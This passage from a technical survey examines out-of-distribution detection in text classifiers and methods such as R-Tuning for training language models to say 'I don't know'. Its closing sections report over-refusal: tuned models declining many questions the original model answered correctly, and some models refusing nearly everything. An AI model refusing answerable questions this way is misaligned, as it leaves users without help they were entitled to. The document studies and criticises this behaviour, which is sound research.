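where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training vectors vary around their class averages in each direction. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training texts hardly differ. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A text 2 units from the average scores 2²/4 = 1 in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second, although the ordinary distance is the same.

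Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied this score to requests to digital assistants. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the supported intents and compared the distance with softmax confidence from the same model. On CLINC150, which has 150 supported intents, using distance instead of softmax confidence raised the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.984 and reduced the share of supported requests wrongly flagged at 95% recall from 11.6% to 6.8%. Distance also did better on their other data sets, and distillation largely preserved its performance while weakening that of the softmax score.

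Their analysis of the vectors helps explain this. After fine-tuning, the averages of the 150 intents were nearly at right angles to one another, and each request pointed almost exactly towards the average of its own intent. Supported requests therefore varied in only about 150 directions, far fewer than the space has. Unsupported requests also deviated in the remaining directions, where supported requests varied very little, so the formula magnified the deviation. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa showed almost no such difference between supported and unsupported requests, and Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was crucial.

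Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, seem to have found that fine-tuning can make a pretrained model worse at detecting unfamiliar text. They used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning, treated 20 Newsgroups as the normal data, and measured distances to texts from seven other data sets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of newsgroup posts, the detector accepted no outliers from six of the seven and 1.2% from IMDB. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, it accepted between 9% and 29% of outliers, depending on the data set.

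The two papers used different outliers, which explains most of the conflict. A pretrained network groups texts by domain. Before fine-tuning, the averages of the twenty newsgroups lay about 1.5 degrees apart, so the posts formed one tight cluster and texts from elsewhere fell outside it. Fine-tuning pulled the groups about 90 degrees apart, and texts from elsewhere could fall between them. When Uppaal and colleagues instead divided one collection of news into known and unknown topics, all of it lay in the same cluster. The untuned network had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.88. With a version of the score based on the nearest training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.93.

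A developer who needs both kinds of detection can stop fine-tuning early, as Uppaal and colleagues suggest. Training only a classification layer on top of the unchanged pretrained weights gave just 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Keeping a copy of the original pretrained network alongside the fine-tuned one would avoid the trade-off, but the developer would have to run both.

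The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, partly because the data sets differ in text length. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 Newsgroups and flagged texts to which the model gave a low probability. Against SST-2 the AUROC was 0.008, meaning that an SST-2 sentence almost always got a higher probability than a newsgroup post. Every additional word lowers the probability of a text, and newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences. Reversing the score would give 0.992, so a detector that only counted words could probably separate these two data sets almost as well. IMDB reviews are about as long as newsgroup posts, and they were the only source on which untuned RoBERTa made noticeable errors. Even there it made few, so length does not fully explain the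 results.

The other is that some of the detected texts did not need to be detected. With IMDB as the normal data and SST-2 as the outliers, untuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.996, and fine-tuning lowered it to 0.89. But both datasets consist of film reviews, and in the 2020 study a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB labelled 91% of SST-2 correctly. This is the same problem as with the Yelp reviews.

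### Large language models as detectors

Larger models narrow the gap between how well far and near outliers are detected. Liu and colleagues found the smallest of four LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), weaker on unfamiliar banking requests than on far outliers. With a distance based on the angle between vectors, the AUROC on those requests rose from 0.89 for that model to 0.96 for the 65-billion-parameter model, with most of the gain between 30 and 65 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the supported banking intents also raised its AUROC to 0.96, so a little task data helped as much here as a ninefold increase in size.

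The fine-tuning method also matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to write out the class name, a task close to its pretraining, and compared this with the usual method of adding a new classification layer. Writing out the name better preserved the separation between normal texts and outliers as training went on.

When the score is the probability of the text rather than a distance, pretraining can make detection worse. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, compared a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a model of the same kind trained from scratch on the normal data only. With film reviews as the normal data, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.93 and the one trained from scratch 0.97. They suggest that the pretraining data may have included the outliers or similar text, so the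 fine-tuned model gives them a fairly high probability. They got the best result, 0.98, by training a fresh model on film reviews to imitate the fine-tuned one.

Zhang and colleagues used the same breadth to detect outliers. They divided the probability that the original model assigns to a text by the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to it. Fine-tuning on newsgroup posts makes such posts more probable, so their ratio is lower than that of other text. Text length affects both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels. The ratio was essentially perfect on far outliers, including IMDB. On CLINC150 it reached 0.92, well below the 0.98 they obtained by rerunning the distance method of Podolskiy and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distance method benefits from the dataset's many intent labels, which the ratio does not use.

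The researchers also tried to detect questions outside the field of a specialist model, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. This is closer to the problem of deciding when a language model should say "I don't know". When applied to the question alone, the ratio did worse than chance on two of three sets of general questions, with AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13. When applied to the model's answer, it reached 0.64 and 0.61 on those two sets and 0.92 on the third. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, MetaMath calculated a percentage and answered 30. Such a strange answer shows that the question lies outside the fine-tuning data, but it is little evidence of whether the model has learned the fact. A mathematics problem too hard for MetaMath would still resemble the fine-tuning data, so the ratio might not flag it.

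More recent work looks for a finer signal in the model's internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into many separate features, each ideally standing for a recognizable concept. The method records the ten strongest features at each layer of Google's Gemma 2 and treats a text as an outlier if the step from one layer's features to the next layer's is rare among in-scope texts. In a preliminary version, checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking single features. But near outliers were again much harder to detect than far ones, and the performance of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model dropped sharply on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this drop to features that are too coarse to tell 150 specific intents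 apart.

### What auxiliary outliers can still add

For far outliers, then, a developer who scores texts by distance has little need for auxiliary outliers. The case for them is stronger when the score comes from the classifier's output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 to sort online comments into toxic, non-toxic and a third class for outliers. They used Llama 3 to generate the training outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal comments, the detector accepted no mathematics problems and no programming tasks. Four scores computed from the outputs of an ordinary two-class model accepted between 96% and 100% of the mathematics problems.

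This shows how badly output scores can fail even on a large pretrained model. But Abbas and colleagues did not compare their synthetic outliers with distances on pretrained features, which might well have detected mathematics and code on their own, so the result doesn't show that the synthetic outliers were necessary. They also trained a separate detector for each test, using synthetic outliers written to resemble the outliers in that test. In one experiment, however, a detector trained on synthetic hate speech and mathematics rejected every programming task, although its training data included none.

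The results on closer outliers are more mixed. The detector accepted 10% of film reviews and 13% of machine-written hate speech, compared with 62% and 84% for the best output score. (Hate speech is a debatable outlier for a toxicity classifier, because the classifier's labels still apply to it.) In a second task, the normal data was one category of harmful chatbot replies and the outliers came from other categories. The detector accepted 56% and 66% of the outliers in two tests. Training on real examples from the tested outlier categories lowered these rates to 22% and 51%, so even with ideal auxiliary outliers, the detector missed about half in one test.

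Pretraining can't determine where the boundary between supported and unsupported requests lies, because that depends on the assistant's job. One CLINC150 intent covers sending a text message, and Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message aloud. Both requests are ordinary English about text messages, and a network could represent their meanings perfectly without any indication that the assistant supports only one of them. The labelled examples of sending give a hint, and an auxiliary outlier about reading would show it directly, but a sentence from Wikipedia would not.

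## Outliers that resemble real requests

If the bank's assistant cannot open accounts, "Can I open a joint account?" is an outlier, but like "What's my balance?" it is a short first-person question about an account. A Wikipedia sentence such as "The river rises in the northern hills" makes no request, contains no "I" or "my" and has nothing to do with money. A network can fit Wikipedia outliers by using any of these differences, without learning how opening an account differs from checking a balance. Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove similarly easy cues in 2018.

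### Requests an assistant might really receive

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset for testing assistants on plausible requests they don't support. It contains 22,500 in-scope requests, covering 150 intents in ten domains such as banking and travel, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the style is similar. Some out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write in-scope ones, and others came from prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Out-of-scope examples include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

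Such data is expensive to collect because somebody has to check every request against all 150 intents. Only about 69% of the requests workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope.

Wikipedia sentences would be an easy substitute for real out-of-scope requests, and Larson and colleagues tried them. One version of their system first used BERT to decide whether a request was in scope. Trained on 1,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope requests, it caught 46.5% of the out-of-scope test requests. Trained on all 15,000 in-scope requests, the same 250 out-of-scope requests and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences, it caught 40.4%. The number of in-scope requests changed too, so Wikipedia may not explain the whole drop. But a BERT classifier with an extra class for out-of-scope requests caught 59.2% after training on the same 15,000 and 250 requests without Wikipedia. Wikipedia sentences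 made up 98% of the enlarged outlier set, so a network could fit nearly all of it while learning little from the 250 real requests. The Wikipedia sentences did help three simpler classifiers, which had caught only 23% to 32% without them.

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones more in style than in subject. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) found that only four of the 100 they examined concerned banking. For a harder test, they withheld five of the fifteen banking intents, such as freezing an account, and kept similar ones, such as asking about a blocked account. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten examples of each remaining intent, without outliers, and rejected requests when its confidence was low. With the threshold tuned for CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests, the model caught 95.6% of them and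 handled 89.2% of supported requests correctly. With the threshold tuned for the withheld banking requests, it caught 86.4% of those and handled 76.6% of supported requests correctly.

A single average over all kinds of outlier can hide this weakness. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building text classifiers, divides its test outliers equally among four grades of distance. The closest are withheld classes from the same category as the supported ones, and the furthest are gibberish. A detector that missed every outlier in the closest grade and caught all the others would still catch 75% of the outliers.

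### Mixing the features of two intents

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made close outliers out of the supported requests themselves. BERT turns each request into a vector of 768 numbers. During training, their method repeatedly picks two requests with different intents and mixes their vectors:

h = θ × h₁ + (1 − θ) × h₂

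where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a transfer request had the vector (4, 0) and a balance request had (0, 4), θ = 0.75 would give (3, 1). No sentence corresponds to this mixture. The method passes it straight to the classification layers as an outlier, on the assumption that difficult unsupported requests lie in the gaps between supported intents.

The method also uses easier outliers, which are unrelated sentences from a reading-comprehension test (SQuAD 2.0) and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. Each training batch contains about four mixed vectors for every supported request and every unrelated sentence.

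Both kinds of outlier go into one extra class. A network with K supported intents has K + 1 logits and is trained on all of them with ordinary cross-entropy, −log p(correct class). For the bank, this adds a fourth logit for "none of these". Outlier exposure can only push the three intents towards a probability of one third each, but this network can give "none of these" a probability of 0.95, and the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold. As with outlier exposure, the loss places no constraint on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

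Zhan and colleagues trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's intents. In the test, they counted requests for the remaining intents as outliers, along with the 1,200 out-of-scope requests. With 25% of intents known, their method's accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 76.5% for the best competing method, which fine-tuned the same BERT model on the known intents and then applied a separate outlier detector. With 75% known, the gap was much smaller, at 88.1% against 86.3%.

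Accuracy is misleading when so few intents are known. In the 25% setting, about 80% of the test requests are outliers, so a system that rejected everything would score about 80% and beat the best rival. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of a class's requests that the system finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. On known intents, the new method's F1 score was 80.4% and the rival's was 67.3%, so the improvement in this setting was real. With 75% of intents known, the two methods scored about the same on known intents (89.5% and 89.6%), and the new method was better only on outliers (86.3% and 83.1%).

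Zhan and colleagues removed each kind of outlier in turn to find out which ones mattered. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for rejecting everything depends only on the make-up of the test set.

| Intents known | Reject everything | No outliers | Unrelated sentences only | Mixed vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 | 19.8 | 37.6 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| 50% | 61 | 38.8 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
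| 75% | 41 | 57.4 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 88.1 |

Mixed vectors were far more useful than unrelated sentences. The 25% row exaggerates the difference, since rejecting too many requests barely lowers accuracy there, but the difference was still almost 15 points with 75% of intents known. Adding unrelated sentences to the mixed vectors gained another four to six points. When Zhan and colleagues took the unrelated sentences from a set of banking requests or from programming questions instead, accuracy changed by less than one point.

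The network might recognize a mixed vector by its length. Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning puts the average vectors of different intents nearly at right angles. A vector halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so the network could flag short vectors whatever they represent. This might be a reasonable cue, because unsupported requests may also produce weak features. Zhan and colleagues did not test which cue their classifier used. However, the requests for withheld intents come from the same collection as those for known intents, so a difference in writing style can't explain the result.

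A vector mixed from two intents may also coincide with a third, in which case its outlier label is false. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy on banking requests fell markedly when they used 5,000 mixed vectors per batch instead of 400.

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) later reported weaker results for the extra-class method. With 75% of intents known, its F1 score on CLINC150 outliers was 79.6%, compared with the 86.3% originally reported. Two methods that fit a boundary around each intent and use no outliers scored 84.9% and 86.0%. The gap was much larger on programming questions, where the extra-class method averaged 49.7% and the simpler boundary method averaged 84.3%.

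Rashwan and colleagues' detector uses the same two kinds of outlier and averages 95.9% on CLINC150, but much of its advantage seems to come from the networks that produce the vectors. In one test on banking requests, they replaced a network adapted to assistant requests with a general one and kept the outliers the same. The F1 score on unsupported requests fell from 94.2% to 86.6%. They conclude that outliers built from the task's own data are often more useful than large amounts of unrelated text. Their experiment on quantity only weakly supports this, because they increased both kinds together, from ten of each to 1,000. On CLINC150 and the banking requests, even ten of each gave good results.

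### Masking the words that matter

A classifier can remain confident about a request after the words that gave the request its meaning are masked. Zhang and colleagues took requests that RoBERTa had confused with a supported intent and masked the words that the true and supported intents had most in common. One request about when a water bill was due became "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___". RoBERTa classified it as a question about the amount of a bill, with 84% confidence.

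*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train against this kind of error. The method first fine-tunes a model such as RoBERTa on the task and measures the Mahalanobis distance from each training text to the nearest class. The largest of these distances marks the edge of the in-distribution region. The method then ranks the words of each text by attention, the weight that the model gives each word when it computes the vector for the whole text. It masks the words one at a time, starting with the one that has the most attention, and measures the distance again after each, until the text crosses the edge.

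In "Transfer 50 pounds to my sister", the method might mask "transfer" first. If "50 pounds to my sister" still looks like a transfer, it then masks "pounds". Once the masked text crosses the edge, it becomes an outlier. A fresh copy of the model then trains on the original texts and the outliers. Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy on the supported classes with a term that pulls the vectors of each class together and pushes different classes apart, treating the outliers as one more class.

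The outliers end up fairly close to the task's data. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on a version of CLINC150 with half the usual training requests. On a common scale, the average distance from the nearest intent was 3 for supported test requests, 19 for masked requests and at least 33 for texts from other datasets. When they kept masking beyond the edge, detection got worse.

The improvement on near outliers was small. On the reduced CLINC150, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 97.5% with masked outliers and 96.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and the same distance score. Training that pulled classes together and pushed them apart without any outliers had already reached 97.4%. On news articles, with the five commonest topics as normal data and 36 others as outliers, the three figures were 81.8%, 79.8% and 80.2%. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, masked outliers brought no clear benefit on either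 dataset. (For BERT, the paper's figures for ordinary fine-tuning and for contrastive training without outliers are almost all identical, which may be a copying error.)

The method's largest gain came with film reviews as normal data and Yelp reviews as outliers, where the AUROC rose from 64.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.8%. This test is of doubtful value because, as in the earlier tests, a sentiment classifier has little reason to reject Yelp reviews. The same objection applies to the method's worst result, an AUROC of about 61% on IMDB reviews that editors had rewritten to reverse their verdict. A rewritten review is still a film review with a clear sentiment, so a classifier should label it.

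Ordinary requests contain no masks, so a network could detect every training outlier by looking for one. Kim and colleagues replaced the masks with random words during retraining to prevent this. On the reduced CLINC150, this raised the AUROC from 96.3% to 97.5%. The version that kept the masks did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning without outliers, as expected if the network had relied on them.

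Random words also garble the text, as in "Gravel 50 Tuesday to my sister", so a network could learn to flag garbled text instead of text without a supported intent. Kim and colleagues did not test this directly, but they compared their outliers with ones made by masking words at random. These should be about as garbled, but they often keep their important words. Random masking gave 96.3% on the reduced CLINC150, again below ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of words mattered there. On film reviews against Yelp, however, random masking reached 92.0%, less than a point below the full method, so the choice of words made little difference in that test.

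Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022), in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, made the opposite choice, keeping the words with high attention and randomly masking the rest so that a network could no longer rely on keywords without their context. Compared with the same distance score after ordinary training, the AUROC rose from 76.9% to 81.1% on one set of assistant dialogues and from 73.1% to 74.1% on another, but on the second set the false alarm rate also rose, from 63.8% to 69.3%. They left the masks in the text, so their network could have used them as a cue. It must have used something else too, because it improved on real dialogues, which contain no masks.

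### Outliers written by a language model

Unlike mixing or masking, a language model can write a fluent request for a service that the assistant does not offer. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, by Xu, Ren and Jia, describes an early version of this idea. The researchers gave GPT-3 the names of the known classes, such as "World, Sports, Sci/Tech", and had it continue the list. They used a thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known classes, and also removed the name of the class withheld for testing so that the method had no direct hint of it. They then gave a smaller model, GPT-J, one real example from each known class and a new label such as "entertainment", and had it write an example to match the new label. This produced 100,000 outliers.

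The generators made many mistakes. In a sample of the generated news items, only 41% belonged to a new class, and about half belonged to a class the classifier already knew. Ordinary outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class equal probability on all of these items, including sports stories that belong to a known class. On a small set of questions sorted by type, outlier exposure cut accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%. The training set had only 2,800 labelled questions, so the mislabelled outliers could easily outweigh them.

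Xu, Ren and Jia therefore used a gentler loss on outliers. If c(x) is the top-class probability for a labelled text and c(x′) that for a generated one, the penalty is

max(0, c(x′) − c(x))

averaged over pairs. A generated text with a confidence of 0.60 costs nothing beside a labelled text at 0.90, while one at 0.95 costs 0.05. The loss only requires outliers to have lower confidence than normal texts, so a sports story among the outliers does less harm. With this loss, accuracy on the question set stayed at 96.4%.

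They used the same loss to compare several sources of outliers. In each test, the classifier had to detect examples of classes withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Training outliers | Question types | News | Emotions | Relations between people or things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 |
| Generated without new labels | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 |
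| Generated for new labels | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 |
| Real examples of the withheld classes | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 |

Generated text did better than Wikipedia on all four tasks, although neither was meaningfully better than guessing on the last one. The bottom row is an upper limit that a developer could not normally reach, since nobody has examples of every unsupported request in advance. Generated text fell well short of that limit, so even plausible generated outliers provided only part of the benefit of real ones.

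A classifier might also learn to recognize the generator's style, and the same problem could affect unanswerable questions written to train language models. The third row of the table provides a partial check. GPT-J wrote those examples too, from real examples but without a new label, so they should mostly share the same style. The improvement from that row to the next must therefore come from the new labels, not merely from machine-written text. But the third row already showed most of the improvement over using no outliers, even though only 26% of its news items belonged to a new class. Style alone is unlikely to explain this, because people wrote the withheld test examples, and recognizing GPT-J's prose would not help detect them. The researchers did not directly test what the classifier learned from the examples in this row.

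In the more recent work by Abbas and colleagues, the detector could have used style to identify the machine-written hate speech, because people wrote the normal comments. Style would not have helped with the film reviews, which people also wrote, yet the detector did about as well on them. Style should also have helped little in the task with harmful chatbot replies, because the normal data and near outliers came from the same collection. The detector did worst on this task, but the outliers' close similarity in subject to the normal data may explain this as well as the lack of differences in style does. Abbas and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

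They tested whether the extra class was necessary by replacing the three-class network with the original two-class toxicity classifier and a separate detector that only decided whether a comment was an outlier. The detector, trained on the same generated text, accepted 8% of film reviews, compared with 10% for the three-class network. The pair also kept the original 92.0% accuracy on normal comments, compared with 90.0% for the three-class network. They attribute most of the method's success to the generated outliers rather than the classifier's design.

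### Using the same request as both normal and outlier

A classifier can exploit generator style or masks only because its outliers and its normal data are different texts. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) avoids this by using every training request twice. Each time, the language model Llama 3.1 8B receives the request with descriptions of three intents. In the first copy, the intents are the three that a smaller classifier ranks highest, and the target answer is the correct intent. In the second copy, they are three randomly chosen wrong intents, and the target is "out of scope".

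"Transfer 50 pounds to my sister" is in scope when money transfers are on the list of intents given to the model and out of scope when they are not. The wording is the same in both cases, so the model has to use the list. But it could learn to answer "out of scope" whenever the listed intents look random, because a classifier's top three intents for a message about a card will often all concern cards, while three random intents will have little in common. This shortcut would fail on a real unsupported request, for which the classifier would again supply three similar intents. Replacing the random intents with the wrong intents most similar to the right one would weaken the cue.

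With category descriptions, a classifier may not even need outliers for training. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort texts into categories with written descriptions. The classifier can also choose an "out of scope" category for texts that are "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". On CLINC150, it assigned 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests to this category and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 supported ones, or about 2%.

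Some of its errors came from descriptions that were too narrow or from an overly literal reading. It took "sorry i missed that" as an apology and rejected it, although the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. Other errors were in CLINC150, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope despite having a weather intent, and files three messages about a lost school report card under lost bank cards. When detectors differ by a few tenths of a point on CLINC150, as Kim and colleagues' did, labeling errors like these could account for some of the difference.

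## Fine-tuning a language model to say "I don't know"

Question-answering systems can also receive near outliers, such as questions that look ordinary but have no answer in the supplied text. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 such questions to a reading-comprehension data set to make SQuAD 2.0. The system receives a paragraph and a question and must either copy the answer from the paragraph or abstain.

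The crowd workers who wrote the unanswerable questions had to stay on the paragraph's subject and make sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and a system can wrongly answer with the eagle act. The best of three systems scored 67.6 out of 100 on the development questions. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable questions were ordinary ones paired with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when a program had made them by swapping names, numbers or antonyms. On the final test it scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5, while a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

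Whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question doesn't depend on the model, so people can write unanswerable questions in advance. Without a paragraph, the model has to answer from what it retained in pretraining, which differs between models. The developer can only find out which questions a given model should answer with "I don't know" by testing it on them.

### Sorting the questions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) proposed the standard method for fine-tuning a language model to say "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning as one of two training methods because of its "broad adoption".

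Two of the paper's example questions are "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" (Jakarta) and "Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die?" (Paris). Suppose both are in the training set, and the pretrained model answers Jakarta to the first and Lyon to the second.

1. The developer puts every training question to the pretrained model once and checks the answers. The Lion Air question goes into a "certain" set and the Le Bas question into an "uncertain" one.
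2. The developer writes a training text for each question, consisting of the question, the correct answer, a fixed sentence asking whether the model is sure, and a reply. The Lion Air text has "Jakarta" and ends with "I am sure". The Le Bas text has "Paris" and ends with "I am unsure".
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these texts with the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the answer and the closing reply but not to the question.

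After training, the model answers a new question, and the program then adds the sentence about being sure and the words "I am". The confidence score combines the probability the model gives to "sure" with the probability of its answer.

In training, the answer before "I am unsure" is always correct. The model is therefore never trained to output "unsure" after a mistake like "Lyon", which is where it should use the word. It is also trained to state facts that it did not have.

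A second version replaces the answer to the Le Bas question with one of sixteen phrases, such as "It is not known", and keeps the plain answer to the Lion Air question. In the paper's example, the model tuned this way replied that it was "impossible to know" where Le Bas died. This is false, since he died in Paris. The phrases came from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), which introduced a collection of questions that nobody can answer. Some of the phrases are true only of such questions, so the training treats a fact that this model doesn't know as one that nobody knows.

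The third version doesn't need correct answers to sort the questions. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and the developer calculates the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten replies that give answer a. Ten replies of "Jakarta" have an entropy of 0. If the Le Bas question gets four replies of Lyon, three of Paris, two of Marseille and one of Rome, the entropy is 1.28. The half of the questions with the highest entropy become "unsure" and the rest "sure". A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0 as well, so its mistake would get the label "sure". And the cut at one half is the same for a model that knows 20% of the answers as for one that knows 80%.

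### Ranking answers on new subjects

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which are old and small by current standards. They used two sets of questions labelled by subject and trained on only some of the subjects in each. ParaRel has short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, including law and computer science.

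Their main measure was average precision. The answers are ranked from most to least confident, the share of answers correct so far is calculated at each correct answer, and these shares are averaged. If a model's three answers, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives roughly the model's accuracy. A model can therefore improve its average precision by ranking its answers better or just by getting more questions right.

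On the subjects it trained on, R-Tuning barely differed from ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, where both had an average precision of 93% to 94%. These are the results on the other subjects, in percent:

| Model | ParaRel, ordinary tuning | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, entropy version | MMLU, ordinary tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
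| LLaMA-7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 67.4 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

R-Tuning won four of the six comparisons. The smallest model's MMLU results mean little because it was close to guessing among four options. The two large gains came from LLaMA-13B, but the one on ParaRel may overstate R-Tuning's benefit. After ordinary tuning, LLaMA-13B scored 14 points lower than LLaMA-7B, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary tuning makes a model's confidence less reliable, but an unlucky training run could also explain it. LLaMA-7B, which did not have an unusually low score, ranked its ParaRel answers better after ordinary tuning than after either version of R-Tuning.

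The entropy version beat a method that needs more computation at test time in all twelve comparisons, which covered both familiar and new subjects. The other method takes a model tuned in the ordinary way, has it answer each test question ten times, and uses the share of the most common answer as its confidence. On new ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9% with the entropy version and 69.1% with repeated sampling. Part of this gain came from more accurate answers (48.4% against 40.8%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict "sure" or "unsure" changes the model's internal representation in a way that helps it with the easier questions, but they did not isolate this effect.

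The researchers also trained on five data sets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary tuning with all three models, by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points. However, ordinary tuning ranked answers by the probability of the answer alone, while R-Tuning also used the probability of "sure". HaluEval is also more similar to the training data than another data set might be. One of its questions asks which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and a question from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, asks which of two magazines started first. Both questions come with background text.

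### Refusing questions that have no answer

R-Tuning's most striking results are on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA's questions have false premises ("List the reason why mice can catch cats?"), NEC's ask about invented things, such as the lifespan of a "Leogoteo", and the rest are the unanswerable part of SelfAware, the collection from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* The R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of these questions. Models with ordinary tuning refused 1% to 35%, and untuned models refused 2% to 28%, although their prompts allowed them to refuse. The replacement version raised the rates to between 98% and 99.9%.

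A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test. SelfAware also contains 2,337 answerable questions, which its makers chose because they were the closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues left these out, and their other two test sets contained none. The results show that the models became willing to refuse, but we would need their refusal rate on answerable questions to know whether they had learned to tell the two kinds apart.

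In their other results, OpenLLaMA-3B answered only 2.4% of the questions on new subjects after training on MMLU with the replacement version, and LLaMA-7B answered only 13%. Models that answer so rarely would probably refuse almost any set of questions, answerable or not.

Whether a model refuses to answer may also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know", and the model stopped refusing entirely when the test prompts omitted that instruction.

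### How many good answers are lost

For the replacement version, Zhang and colleagues also report how well the original model did on the questions that the tuned model answered. This lets us calculate over-refusal in the strict sense, which is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the tuned model declined to answer. All figures are percentages for ParaRel.

| Model | Subjects | Questions answered | Original accuracy on answered questions | Original accuracy on refused questions | Over-refusal |
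|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | familiar | 45 | 71 | 8 | 12 |
| LLaMA-7B | familiar | 44 | 72 | 11 | 16 |
| LLaMA-13B | familiar | 44 | 79 | 12 | 17 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | new | 41 | 47 | 19 | 37 |
| LLaMA-7B | new | 28 | 63 | 23 | 49 |
| LLaMA-13B | new | 30 | 69 | 20 | 40 |

The models were good at choosing which questions to answer on familiar subjects, and their choices were still informative on new subjects. The original LLaMA-7B had been right on 63% of the questions on new subjects that the tuned model answered, and on only 23% of those it refused. But the tuned model also refused about half of the questions that the original had got right. It answered 19.5% of all the questions on new subjects correctly, compared with 34.4% before tuning and 43.4% after ordinary tuning.

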